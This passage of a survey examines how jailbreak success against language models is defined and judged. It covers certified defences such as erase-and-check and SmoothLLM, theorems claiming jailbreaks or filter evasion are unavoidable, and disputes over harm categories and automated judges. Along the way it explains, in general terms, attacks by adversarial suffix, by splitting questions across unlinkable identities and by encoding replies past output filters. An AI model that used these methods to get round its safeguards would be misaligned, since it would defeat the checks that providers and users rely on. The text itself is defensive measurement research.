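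Blanking replies at random is crude, and a better method might withhold fewer harmless answers. But Glukhov and colleagues argue that some loss is inevitable because the same knowledge serves harmless and harmful purposes. An honest user can still learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from the forbidden answer, or if the replies make attackers more confident of permissible answers.

A provider would also need to know which prompts came from the same attacker. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), an attacker can spread the questions over identities that the service can't connect, and if ordinary requests arrive in the same pattern, stronger protection necessarily blocks more of them. The experiments in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) show that such attacks can work in a test setting, but it's unclear how common they are in real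 use.

### Other meanings of "leakage"

Two other papers measure leakage without adopting Glukhov and colleagues' definition of success. Davis and colleagues define leakage as the information a reply gives about the request. A refusal that repeats the request in detail leaks all of it without helping anyone, so they separately define "harmful fulfillment" as a reply that does what the request asked.

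They then use the connection between the two to build a judge. A language model reads only the reply and guesses which request its content would answer, leaving the guess empty if the reply has no substance. The judge then checks whether the guess matches the original request better than it matches a set of decoys. It rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many successful replies whose wording doesn't reveal what the attacker asked.

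Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much an attacker learns from each reply about whether an attempt has succeeded, which affects how fast the attacker can search. In their experiments, attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. For jailbreaks, a moderation classifier decided which attempts had succeeded, so the definition of success still depended on a judge.

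### The definitions compared

Each family needs something that its formula doesn't supply:

| Definition | Object judged | Limit on the attacker | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-based (Wang and colleagues) | Each reply, usually compared with the base request | Any prompt, with access only to the model's inputs and outputs | The judge, and a tolerated probability if the formula is to define security |
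| Output-set (Su and colleagues) | The model's distribution of replies to one prompt | The concept stays fixed, and a new query can move the distribution by at most ε | The set of harmful replies and the threshold p |
| Information-based (Glukhov and colleagues) | The attacker's change in belief over all replies | At most k prompts, with starting beliefs from a specified set | The forbidden answers, the attacker's starting beliefs and the leakage limit ε |

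## Can security against jailbreaks be proved?

Researchers have proved that some defences withstand every attack of a certain kind, and that some kinds of defence must fail. These theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker, the model and the filter. A theorem applies to a real system only if that system meets its assumptions.

### Erasing what the attacker added

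Many automated attacks append a suffix, usually a string of gibberish, to the base request. A filter that recognises the plain request may then miss it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure called erase-and-check, which prevents such misses for suffixes of up to d tokens. The filter checks the whole prompt, then checks it again after each of the last d tokens is erased, one at a time from the end. If it flags any of these texts, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

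Suppose the bookshop's filter flags "Tell me how the novel ends". Count each word as one token and set d to 3. An attacker adds two nonsense words that fool the filter:

| Words erased | Text the filter checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me how the novel ends lamp river | Missed |
| 1 | Tell me how the novel ends lamp | Missed |
| 2 | Tell me how the novel ends | Flagged |

Whichever two words the attacker picks, erasing them restores the original request. In general, if the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the shortened texts is the original request, which we assumed the filter flags, so the procedure flags the altered prompt. The proof doesn't require listing the possible suffixes, whose number grows exponentially with their length. If the filter's outputs are partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original.

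Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the strength of the guarantee without running an attack, by measuring how often a filter flags plain harmful requests. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 requests, and a small classifier flagged all 120 requests that they had kept out of its training. With erasing, each filter is guaranteed to flag at least the same percentage of these requests when any suffix of up to d tokens is added. When the small classifier checked only the full prompts, without erasing any tokens, an automated search for 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it.

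The guarantee in the example doesn't cover a suffix of four words, nonsense placed in front of the request, or rewording. If the attacker asks "What happens on the last page?", erasing words can't turn this into the original request, so the system blocks it only if the filter flags the new wording or a shortened version of it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 8% of requests that the Llama 2 filter missed in their plain form, which an attacker can choose to send.

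A larger d also gives the filter more chances to flag harmless prompts. "Tell me how the novel ends its first chapter" may be permitted, but erasing the last three words leaves the forbidden question. In tests that erased up to 30 tokens from the end, both filters still let through about 97% or more of harmless prompts.

Kumar and colleagues extended the procedure to tokens that an attacker inserts elsewhere in the prompt, but this requires many more checks. For a 100-token prompt and six added tokens, the filter has to check seven texts if the added tokens are at the end, just under 600 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 1.2 billion if they may be scattered. Even on the short prompts in the experiments, allowing for six scattered tokens took the small classifier 28 seconds per prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts was much faster and still caught over 90% of suffix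 attacks, but this version has no guarantee.

### A probabilistic guarantee

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, based a defence on the fact that suffixes found by automated search tend to stop working when some of their characters are changed. One attack succeeded on 98% of requests against one model and about half against another, but randomly changing 10% of the characters in its suffixes could bring both rates below 1%. The defence makes N copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and has the model answer them all. A judge then marks each reply as jailbroken or safe. The system returns a jailbroken reply if more than half are jailbroken, and a safe one otherwise.

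To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Let a be the probability that a randomly altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies fail, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

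C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If a is 0.8, one copy protects the system 80% of the time and ten copies protect it 99.4% of the time. But if a is 0.4, ten copies protect it 37% of the time and twenty protect it 24% of the time, because the vote tends to favour the attacker.

The value of a depends on how many changes are likely to land in the suffix. In one set of attacks, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If the defence changes 16 characters, about nine land in the suffix on average. That is usually enough to defeat a suffix that stops working after five changes. A suffix that stops working only after 20 changes would always still work after 16, so both a and the probability that the defence succeeds would be zero.

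Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with measurements of existing suffixes. But an attacker need not use a fragile suffix, and a provider can't determine k from an incoming prompt. The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of erase-and-check, which covers every suffix up to a certain length. The formula also doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the request in fluent language. In tests, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, on two of the models. Changing characters also makes harmless questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, one model's accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

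### Limiting how unusual a prompt may be

A limit on inputs need not mention suffixes at all. To apply their limit on rare word sequences, Boreiko and colleagues used a collection of about a trillion tokens to estimate the probability that each token follows each other token. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs of neighbouring tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p₇, and its perplexity is

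(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

If every pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in a billion instead, the perplexity rises to 1,000. The threshold is 38,276, so a window can contain an occasional improbable pair but not a long run of them.

Boreiko and colleagues also count the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) needed to create the jailbreak. This count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware, and it helps to distinguish a defence that blocks attacks from one that only increases the computation needed to find them. On one model, the strongest attack succeeded on 62% of requests whether or not the perplexity filter used the target model itself to calculate perplexity, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter did. A tester with limited computing power could have wrongly concluded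 that this filter blocked the attack.

Boreiko and colleagues provide measurements for this threat model, but no proof. The filter stopped nearly all of the gibberish that the two strongest attacks normally produce. They then changed the attacks to search only among prompts that pass the filter, and the strongest attack's average success rate over ten models fell only from 89% to 82%.

A stricter filter, which passed only 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, had a larger effect and kept the strongest attack's success rate below about 25% on one model. But it would turn away many more honest users. The definition of "ordinary text" also determines which users the system serves. The lenient filter rejected 0.3% of a set of test requests in English, but 29% of them in German and 69% in Finnish.

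### Can training make bad behaviour rare enough?

The best-known negative result concerns models whose training has made a bad behaviour rare but not impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and rate a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They treat the model's output distribution P as a mixture:

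P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Suppose the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and that this prompt needs only about

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

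sentences. Here β measures how easily we can tell text by P₋ from text by P₊.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which of the two components is producing the text, so the prompt changes the components' weights. Each sentence of a suitable prompt adds more than β, on average, to the log odds in favour of P₋. A finite number of such sentences is therefore enough for P₋ to outweigh the other component, however small the initial weight α of P₋ is.

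Wolf and colleagues estimate β at between 5 and 20 for the models they studied. If β is 10, α is one in a billion and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer raises this only to 3.1. Another defence, in which the system generates many replies and returns the best-behaved one, is weak for the same reason: the number of sentences the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. With a thousand replies, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence.

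A real model almost certainly has α above zero, because it gives nearly every text some probability. We can also split any distribution into two parts. But the theorem depends on the much stronger assumptions that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Nobody has shown that a deployed model contains such a component for every kind of forbidden output.

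Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The safety-trained original came to resemble the bad copy once prompts reached about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. This is reasonable evidence that the theory describes how one 2023 model behaves on traits such as agreeableness. It is weaker evidence about dangerous instructions, because a model can behave badly without being able to answer the attacker's question.

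The theorem also applies to the model without any filter on its prompts. A provider could block the prompts that the theorem guarantees exist, or in theory limit users to prompts too short to work. A length limit isn't practical if a few sentences are enough for a jailbreak.

### Harmful replies that remain possible

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their picture of a model's behaviour as a point in a simplex, which a jailbreak moves into the harmful region. They consider a model drawn at random from those that a training process might produce. The probability that an attacker can jailbreak it is at least

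1 − γₛ (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

n is the number of replies the model can give about the harmful concept, and ε is the distance the attacker can move the point. a (unrelated to the a in SmoothLLM) grows with the share of possible replies that are harmful, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its argument grows. γₛ describes how densely training places models in the part of the simplex from which the attacker can't reach the harmful region, compared with an even spread.

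The proof estimates the size of that safe part. An attacker can succeed from any point within ε of the harmful region. When there are many possible replies and enough of them are harmful, these points fill nearly the whole simplex, leaving little room for models that the attacker can't jailbreak.

The strength of this bound depends on γₛ. Suppose that 1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)) is 0.01. The theorem then guarantees the attacker a success probability of at least 99% if γₛ is 1 and at least 50% if γₛ is 50, but it guarantees nothing if γₛ is 100 or more. Safety training is supposed to concentrate models in the safe part, which would raise γₛ. Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but this holds only if training hasn't concentrated models there too strongly.

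Su and colleagues also assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without removing them. This is plausible for deployed models, and they cite experiments in which other researchers got harmful replies from safety-trained models just by changing how the software picks tokens. They attribute the remaining harmful replies to a common training method that rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier output distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best possible trade-off between reward and that distance, but this is not enough by itself to determine what an attacker can achieve. When Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful prompts, the average success rate of eleven attacks on HarmBench fell from 42% to 37%. This gives their explanation some support, although most of the problem remained.

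The assumption about ε is harder to defend. It is that the attacker can move the model's output a certain distance towards the harmful region, and whether real attackers can do this is much of what we wanted to find out.

### Why filters can't recognise every disguise

If training can't guarantee security, a provider might rely on a filter. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filters which judge the meaning of a text also have limits. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The usual proof shows that such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program will ever stop running, which is known to be impossible. So no filter can pass exactly the programs whose behaviour is permissible.

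Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although they point to virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard. The theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter could still be secure if it blocked every program that it couldn't verify as harmless. It would then also block some harmless programs, possibly a great many.

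Their second theorem applies to replies of limited length. It assumes that a text is forbidden if the user can convert it into a forbidden text, since someone with the key can still read an encrypted recipe for poison. It also assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. Under these assumptions, a filter on replies must allow all of them or none.

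To see why, suppose the bookshop's filter forbids "the doctor did it" and allows "we close at six". Some reversible code turns the first sentence into the second. The filter can't rule out that the customer is using this code, so it has to forbid "we close at six" as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted reply, so a filter that forbids even one text has to forbid them all.

Deployed models meet these assumptions only in part. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes when they carry out instructions, although a model that can run code makes fewer. The theorem also assumes that the model cooperates, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned to refuse such requests, and it applies only to filters that read just the reply. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the instructions for encoding the reply. But if those instructions amount to a program,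 Glukhov and colleagues argue, Rice's theorem again rules out a general method for predicting their effect.

The theorem's standard for security is also extreme, since it rules out any reply that could conceivably disguise forbidden content. The theorem doesn't show how often forbidden content would get through, which is what matters under a definition that tolerates some probability of failure. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access and monitoring users, as in other areas of computer security. They also mention a filter that passes only pre-approved texts, which makes the model much less useful.

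### What a proof can cover

The certificate for erase-and-check guarantees that if the filter flags a request, the system will also flag certain altered versions of it. The proof doesn't depend on whether the filter identifies harm correctly, so a filter that flagged only the word "hibiscus" would get the same guarantee. SmoothLLM's guarantee has the same limitation, because a response counts as safe whenever the judge marks it as safe.

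To connect a verdict to actual harm, someone has to collect requests, decide which are harmful and test the filter on them, which gives a statistical estimate. Kumar and colleagues' classifier missed none of its 120 test requests, but with a sample of that size the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to requests drawn at random from the same source, and an attacker can instead keep rewording a request until the filter misses it.

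The negative theorems depend less on what people mean by harm. Glukhov and colleagues' result holds for any division of texts into permitted and forbidden, as long as neither group is empty. Wolf and colleagues' result holds for any behaviour that meets their conditions. A provider therefore can't avoid either result just by defining harm more carefully. It has to make one of the other assumptions false, for example by restricting what users may enter or what the model may return.

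Researchers could extend certificates to some forms of rewording. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier methods that guarantee a text classifier's verdict will not change when an attacker replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. The list precisely defines the possible inputs, so a proof can cover all of them. Before a proof could cover every prompt that asks for the same thing, people would have to agree on which prompts those are.

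## Who decides which outputs count as harmful?

In the bookshop, the owner decides that the assistant may not reveal endings, and the tester only has to apply that rule. Researchers testing a general-purpose model have to get the rule from elsewhere, usually from AI companies' usage policies, other researchers' lists from earlier tests, the law or a standards body. These sources agree on the most serious crimes but differ on much else, so one study can count a reply as a successful jailbreak that another would count as ordinary help.

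### Where the categories come from

Many researchers adopt someone else's definition of harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Ten had reused existing datasets, and they often kept the definition of harm that came with the data. Two participants took their harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of such requests. Others selected requests with automatic moderation tools, so the tools' categories and thresholds determined what they studied. Participants rarely challenged these definitions afterwards. One participant did explain his choice, saying he had mostly used requests for illegal suggestions because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe.

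Laws vary between countries, which limits their use as a basis for judging harm. Another participant, who was working abroad, struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law in his home country was different. Regulators' categories also don't match well with those that testers use. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) matches the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to a standard list of harms, and places privacy and intellectual property violations under "cyber offence".

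That standard list comes from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks with companies and academics. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) lists 13 categories, giving priority to harms that met criteria such as being widely recognised internationally as illegal. It tests models on only seven of them. The next version, *AILuminate* (2025), tests models on all 12 of its categories, which include violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and privacy.

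For most crimes, the standard lets a reply describe the crime but not enable, encourage or endorse it. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the model may not urge the user to. A model may share general knowledge that is too vague to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice must carry a disclaimer, even if it is only a correct statement of when to vote. Annotators (the people who label the replies) must not consider whether the advice is accurate, so bad medical advice passes if it has a disclaimer.

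These rules help annotators agree, but another committee could reasonably have chosen different ones. MLCommons also states that it did not design the categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

Practical convenience can change the categories again. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that merges the 12 categories into seven, with pornography, sexual crimes and child abuse material in one category. According to the paper, some hazards were merged because they had too little public training data, and others because they have features in common.

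### Copyright, politics and sexual content

In 2024, MLCommons listed copyright as a category but did not test it. The later version includes copyright among its 12 hazards, each with 1,000 prompts in the official test set. A success rate computed over the whole set would therefore give copyright as much weight as weapons of mass destruction. The standard describes unacceptable replies only as ones that "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party", which does not settle hard cases. Two of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed found it hard to say whether a model violates copyright when it answers a request for Ed Sheeran's lyrics. One of them also removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because its labels did not match his understanding of a copyright violation.

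Definitions of harm differ more on political content. An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policy, which Chouldechova and colleagues examined, forbade "political campaigning or lobbying". AILuminate has no category for campaigning and deals with elections mainly through its rule on advice. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people rate chatbot conversations for safety, and a conversation counted as unsafe if the rater said the chatbot engaged in or downplayed a controversial topic. A speech in favour of a tax reform could therefore be unsafe for Aroyo and colleagues' raters, arguably forbidden under OpenAI's earlier policy, and acceptable under AILuminate.

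The MLCommons standard treats sexual content as harmful only in some settings. It forbids pornography and erotic chat but permits information about sex, and anyone applying it can leave out the whole category if the product is meant to produce sexual content. Whether a model fails for writing an erotic story could therefore depend on the product's purpose.

### An audit of 160 requests

Test requests can also fail to match the policies they are based on. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests they wrote, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even when they sent the requests unmodified, success rates were between 31% and 52%, depending on the model. In some categories, including adult content, the rates reached 80% to 94%.

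Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests behind these figures and found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable interpretation of the policies, so the figures may overstate how unsafe the models were. One request in the adult category is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how subscriptions to adult websites work. If a model answers such a question without a jailbreak, that isn't evidence that a safeguard failed.

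Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten political requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. According to the audit, complying with only one request, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly violate the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations.

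Most of the ten prompts ask whether the model "can" do something, so a model could answer yes without producing anything forbidden. One asks for help with a large number of social media posts for a campaign, and Llama 3 replied with a request for more information but no posts. Another asks for campaign materials suited to different demographic groups but doesn't say that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 responded as if it were about marketing.

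The policy's wording was also open to interpretation. Users were not to "perform or facilitate" the forbidden activities. In response to a request for help building an AI system for lobbying, Llama 3 outlined the steps in terms too general for a beginner to follow, which may or may not count as facilitating.

The audit examines only ten requests in this detail, and Chouldechova and colleagues made the judgments, not OpenAI. Some verdicts also depend on the model's reply. For example, a request for a candidate's policy proposals counts as harmless unless the model invents the proposals. Despite these limits, the original success rate of above 80% can't show that OpenAI failed to enforce its ban if most of the requests don't clearly fall under it.

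### How much people disagree

People can disagree even when they rate the same reply with the same instructions. Aroyo and colleagues collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and had 123 people in the United States rate every one. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters per conversation, while most annotation projects use three to five. Safety experts also labelled the conversations.

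*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) investigated why raters disagreed by modelling each rater's labels with a short list of rules. Each rule calls a conversation unsafe if it contains a certain combination of features, such as a false claim and a change of subject. The study compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

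Some raters misunderstood the task and labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to rate only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly settle the question. Raters with different levels of education also disagreed about a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Those with a college education labelled it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

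Better training of raters can address misunderstandings, and better wording can address unclear instructions, but neither would remove a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues concede that unclear wording and differing values are hard to separate, because anyone who clarifies a rule has to choose whose view it will follow. They also report using all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some of the differences among raters may be due to carelessness.

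*Rating the Raters* (2026) reports agreement among people who rated comments on ten aspects of hate speech. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a comment was respectful, 0.66 for whether it was hate speech and 0.55 for whether it was dehumanising. This agreement is far better than chance, but a different rater would still have given a different answer on many comments.

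In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, people who run jailbreak experiments had similar doubts. One participant did not know whether to count a reply that answers a question about bombs with fictional instructions. Others had seen replies that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. A participant also said that only professionals can judge the accuracy of instructions for making poison gas, yet none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Most participants were academics and all had a background in computer science, so the study is better evidence of which doubts arise than of how common they are.

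### When harm depends on who is asking

Raters who agree on every rule may still lack the facts they need to apply them. For example, a penetration tester breaks into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses, and needs the same tools as a criminal. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories. These categories guide its safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous use.

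| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness), finding weaknesses that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can limit access to known good users |
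| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding weaknesses that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known weaknesses, installing updates, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The judges in most formal definitions receive only the request and the reply, so they can't tell the two apart. A working exploit is the same text whether or not the reader is authorized to use it. To judge correctly, a judge would need a third input describing the user and their authorization.

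Anyone can claim in a prompt to be authorised. Some of AILuminate's test prompts are from imaginary malicious users who offer misleading justifications, such as being an AI safety researcher. A provider that wants to serve real penetration testers therefore has to check their identity outside the conversation. An experimenter can instead specify that the user has no authorisation, but the resulting success rate applies only to unauthorised users.

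The same reply can also change category. Anthropic tries to stop its models from finding weaknesses that no other widely available model can find, but finding them becomes low-risk once competing models can do it too.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a precaution, because a classifier that lets through only clearly safe requests misses fewer dangerous ones. An attacker who gets past such a block may obtain only a scan of a public website. If every bypass counts as a success, that scan counts as much as working ransomware. Experimenters therefore need a success criterion that does not depend on what the classifier blocks.

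### Judging by a published policy

One response to these disagreements is to define a successful attack as a reply that violates a named policy. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging success by an expert's decision on whether the reply breaks the stated rules, and AILuminate tells annotators to set aside their personal views and apply the policy. People who disagree about whether campaign speeches are harmful could still agree on whether a given speech breaks the policy.

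Suppose a model complies with all ten political requests. The success rate is 10% if only clear violations count, 80% if borderline cases count as well, and 100% if every compliant reply counts. The policy's text rules out 100% but doesn't determine whether 10% or 80% is right. A more detailed policy would help, and so would examples of borderline replies with verdicts.

OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues' study, so experimenters have to name the version they applied. If a tester judges each company's model by that company's own policy, a company can improve its score by forbidding less. A comparison between companies therefore needs a single policy, which some developers will not have trained their models to follow. Even so, naming the policy lets readers check a claim, which they can't do when outputs are labelled "harmful" without explanation.

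### Keeping to widely recognised harms

Researchers could also limit their claims to harms that nearly everyone recognises. MLCommons moved in this direction by prioritising internationally recognised crimes. Schwinn and colleagues propose releasing separate benchmarks for different kinds of harm, so that a dispute about copyright, for example, wouldn't affect a result about slurs.

People who agree that a category is harmful may still disagree about which replies belong to it. In *Rating the Raters*, human agreement was lower on the item about genocide (0.64) than on the one about insults (0.72), although far more people would condemn genocide than an insult. Similarly, AILuminate lets a model describe how people create weapons of mass destruction but not enable anyone to create them, and telling the two apart takes expertise.

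Some evidence does favour the narrower approach. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compared human labels with those of the model GPT-4o. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.71 on harmful instructions, 0.61 on political manipulation and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. The gap is modest and may partly reflect GPT-4o's errors rather than disagreement between people.

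Restricting the categories also has a drawback, because a model that reliably refuses to help with murder may still produce defamation or demeaning stereotypes. The claim "secure against requests for help with violent crime" is easier to defend than "secure against jailbreaks", but it does not cover the contested harms that the tester left out.

### Reporting the votes

Researchers can report how raters' votes were divided instead of giving each reply a single label. Suppose all raters consider the same four of ten replies unsafe, 60% consider another three unsafe, and 40% consider the remaining three unsafe. A majority vote gives a success rate of 70%. The rate is 40% if at least 90% of raters must agree that a reply is unsafe, and 100% if a third is enough. Reporting all three rates shows how much the result depends on the threshold.

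A majority vote hides these differences, and it is unreliable with few raters. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time. The labels also depend on which population the raters come from. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree widely on individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Their rules can only mark a reply as unsafe, so the method is less suited to finding replies that the majority labelled unsafe but a group would have considered safe.

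A hundred raters per reply is too expensive for most experiments, and language models are a poor substitute for measuring disagreement. In *Rating the Raters*, models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. On whether a comment was hate speech, the models' alpha was 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the human raters. A panel of models would therefore agree on many cases that people dispute.

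Counting votes also treats misunderstandings as opinions, as with the raters who judged the user's message instead of the reply. And for some replies, opinion is the wrong evidence. If 90 of 100 laypeople think a recipe for poison gas would work and a chemist knows it wouldn't, the chemist's answer should decide whether the recipe is dangerous.

An experimenter can publish the full distribution of votes and let readers choose a threshold, but a filter must either send or withhold each reply. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system also flags replies that only one group considers harmful. This would protect more people from replies they find harmful, but it would also block more replies that most users consider acceptable. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

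## How reliable are the judges that decide whether an attack worked?

Experimenters have to apply their chosen policy to every reply, and a single study can produce thousands. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024. Human labelling had become only the third most common method, behind language models and searches for refusal phrases, mainly because people are slow and expensive. Researchers had not agreed on which automated judge to use instead.

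### Phrase lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest automated judge searches a reply for phrases such as "I am sorry" and records a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But each study compiles its own list of phrases, and a refusal in other words, like the warning about laundry detergent, counts as a success. Ran and colleagues compared eleven versions of this judge with human labels on the same replies. One version caught almost no real successes. The other ten caught at least 85% of them, but about 40% of the replies they counted as successes were failures.

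Some judges are classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled. Some researchers use classifiers built to moderate online content, but these detect openly harmful wording and can miss a reply that explains a crime in neutral language. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 9% of the successful attacks in one of Ran and colleagues' test sets and 3% in the other. The HarmBench classifier suits the task better because it receives a description of the forbidden behaviour and predicts whether the reply is an example of it.

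Researchers can also have a general-purpose language model judge the attack by giving it the request, the reply and written scoring instructions. The result depends on those instructions. Two judges that used OpenAI's chat models with different instructions agreed with the human labels on 79% and 64% of the same replies. A language-model judge can also mistake a reply on a related topic for an answer to the request. Davis and colleagues describe a request about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The model replied with advice on investigating a compromised wallet, and a language-model judge marked the attack as successful.

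### Scoring how useful a reply is

An attacker usually wants help with something, so a reply that merely avoids refusing may be worthless to them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote a rubric that asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s (specificity) and c (convincingness) each run from 1 to 5. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result between 0 and 1.

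Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant who the murderer is. One reply agrees to tell but says only that the culprit had a secret, and it scores 0.25 (s = 1, c = 3). Another names the doctor and explains how he did it, and it scores 0.875 (s = 5, c = 4). Phrase matching counts both as successes. Under the rubric, a reply with no specific, helpful information also counts as a refusal, so a judge that followed it strictly would give the first reply 0.

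Souly and colleagues compared nine judges' scores with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies, using a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while the rubric was off by 0.01. They also ranked 17 jailbreak methods by each judge's scores and by the human ratings. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) was 0.85 for the rubric and −0.39 for phrase matching, which tended to rank the less effective methods higher.

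A convincing reply can still be wrong. The modified StrongREJECT rubric in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaces the question about convincingness with one about correctness, so two studies that both report StrongREJECT scores may have measured different things. *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024) separately measures whether a reply violates a safeguard, how informative it is and how truthful it is. Readers can then choose the measure that fits the harm, since truth matters for poison instructions but not for slurs. The paper compares its method with three existing judges using the F1 score, which combines the share of successful attacks a judge catches with the share of flagged replies that are real successes. Its method improved F1 by 17% on average.

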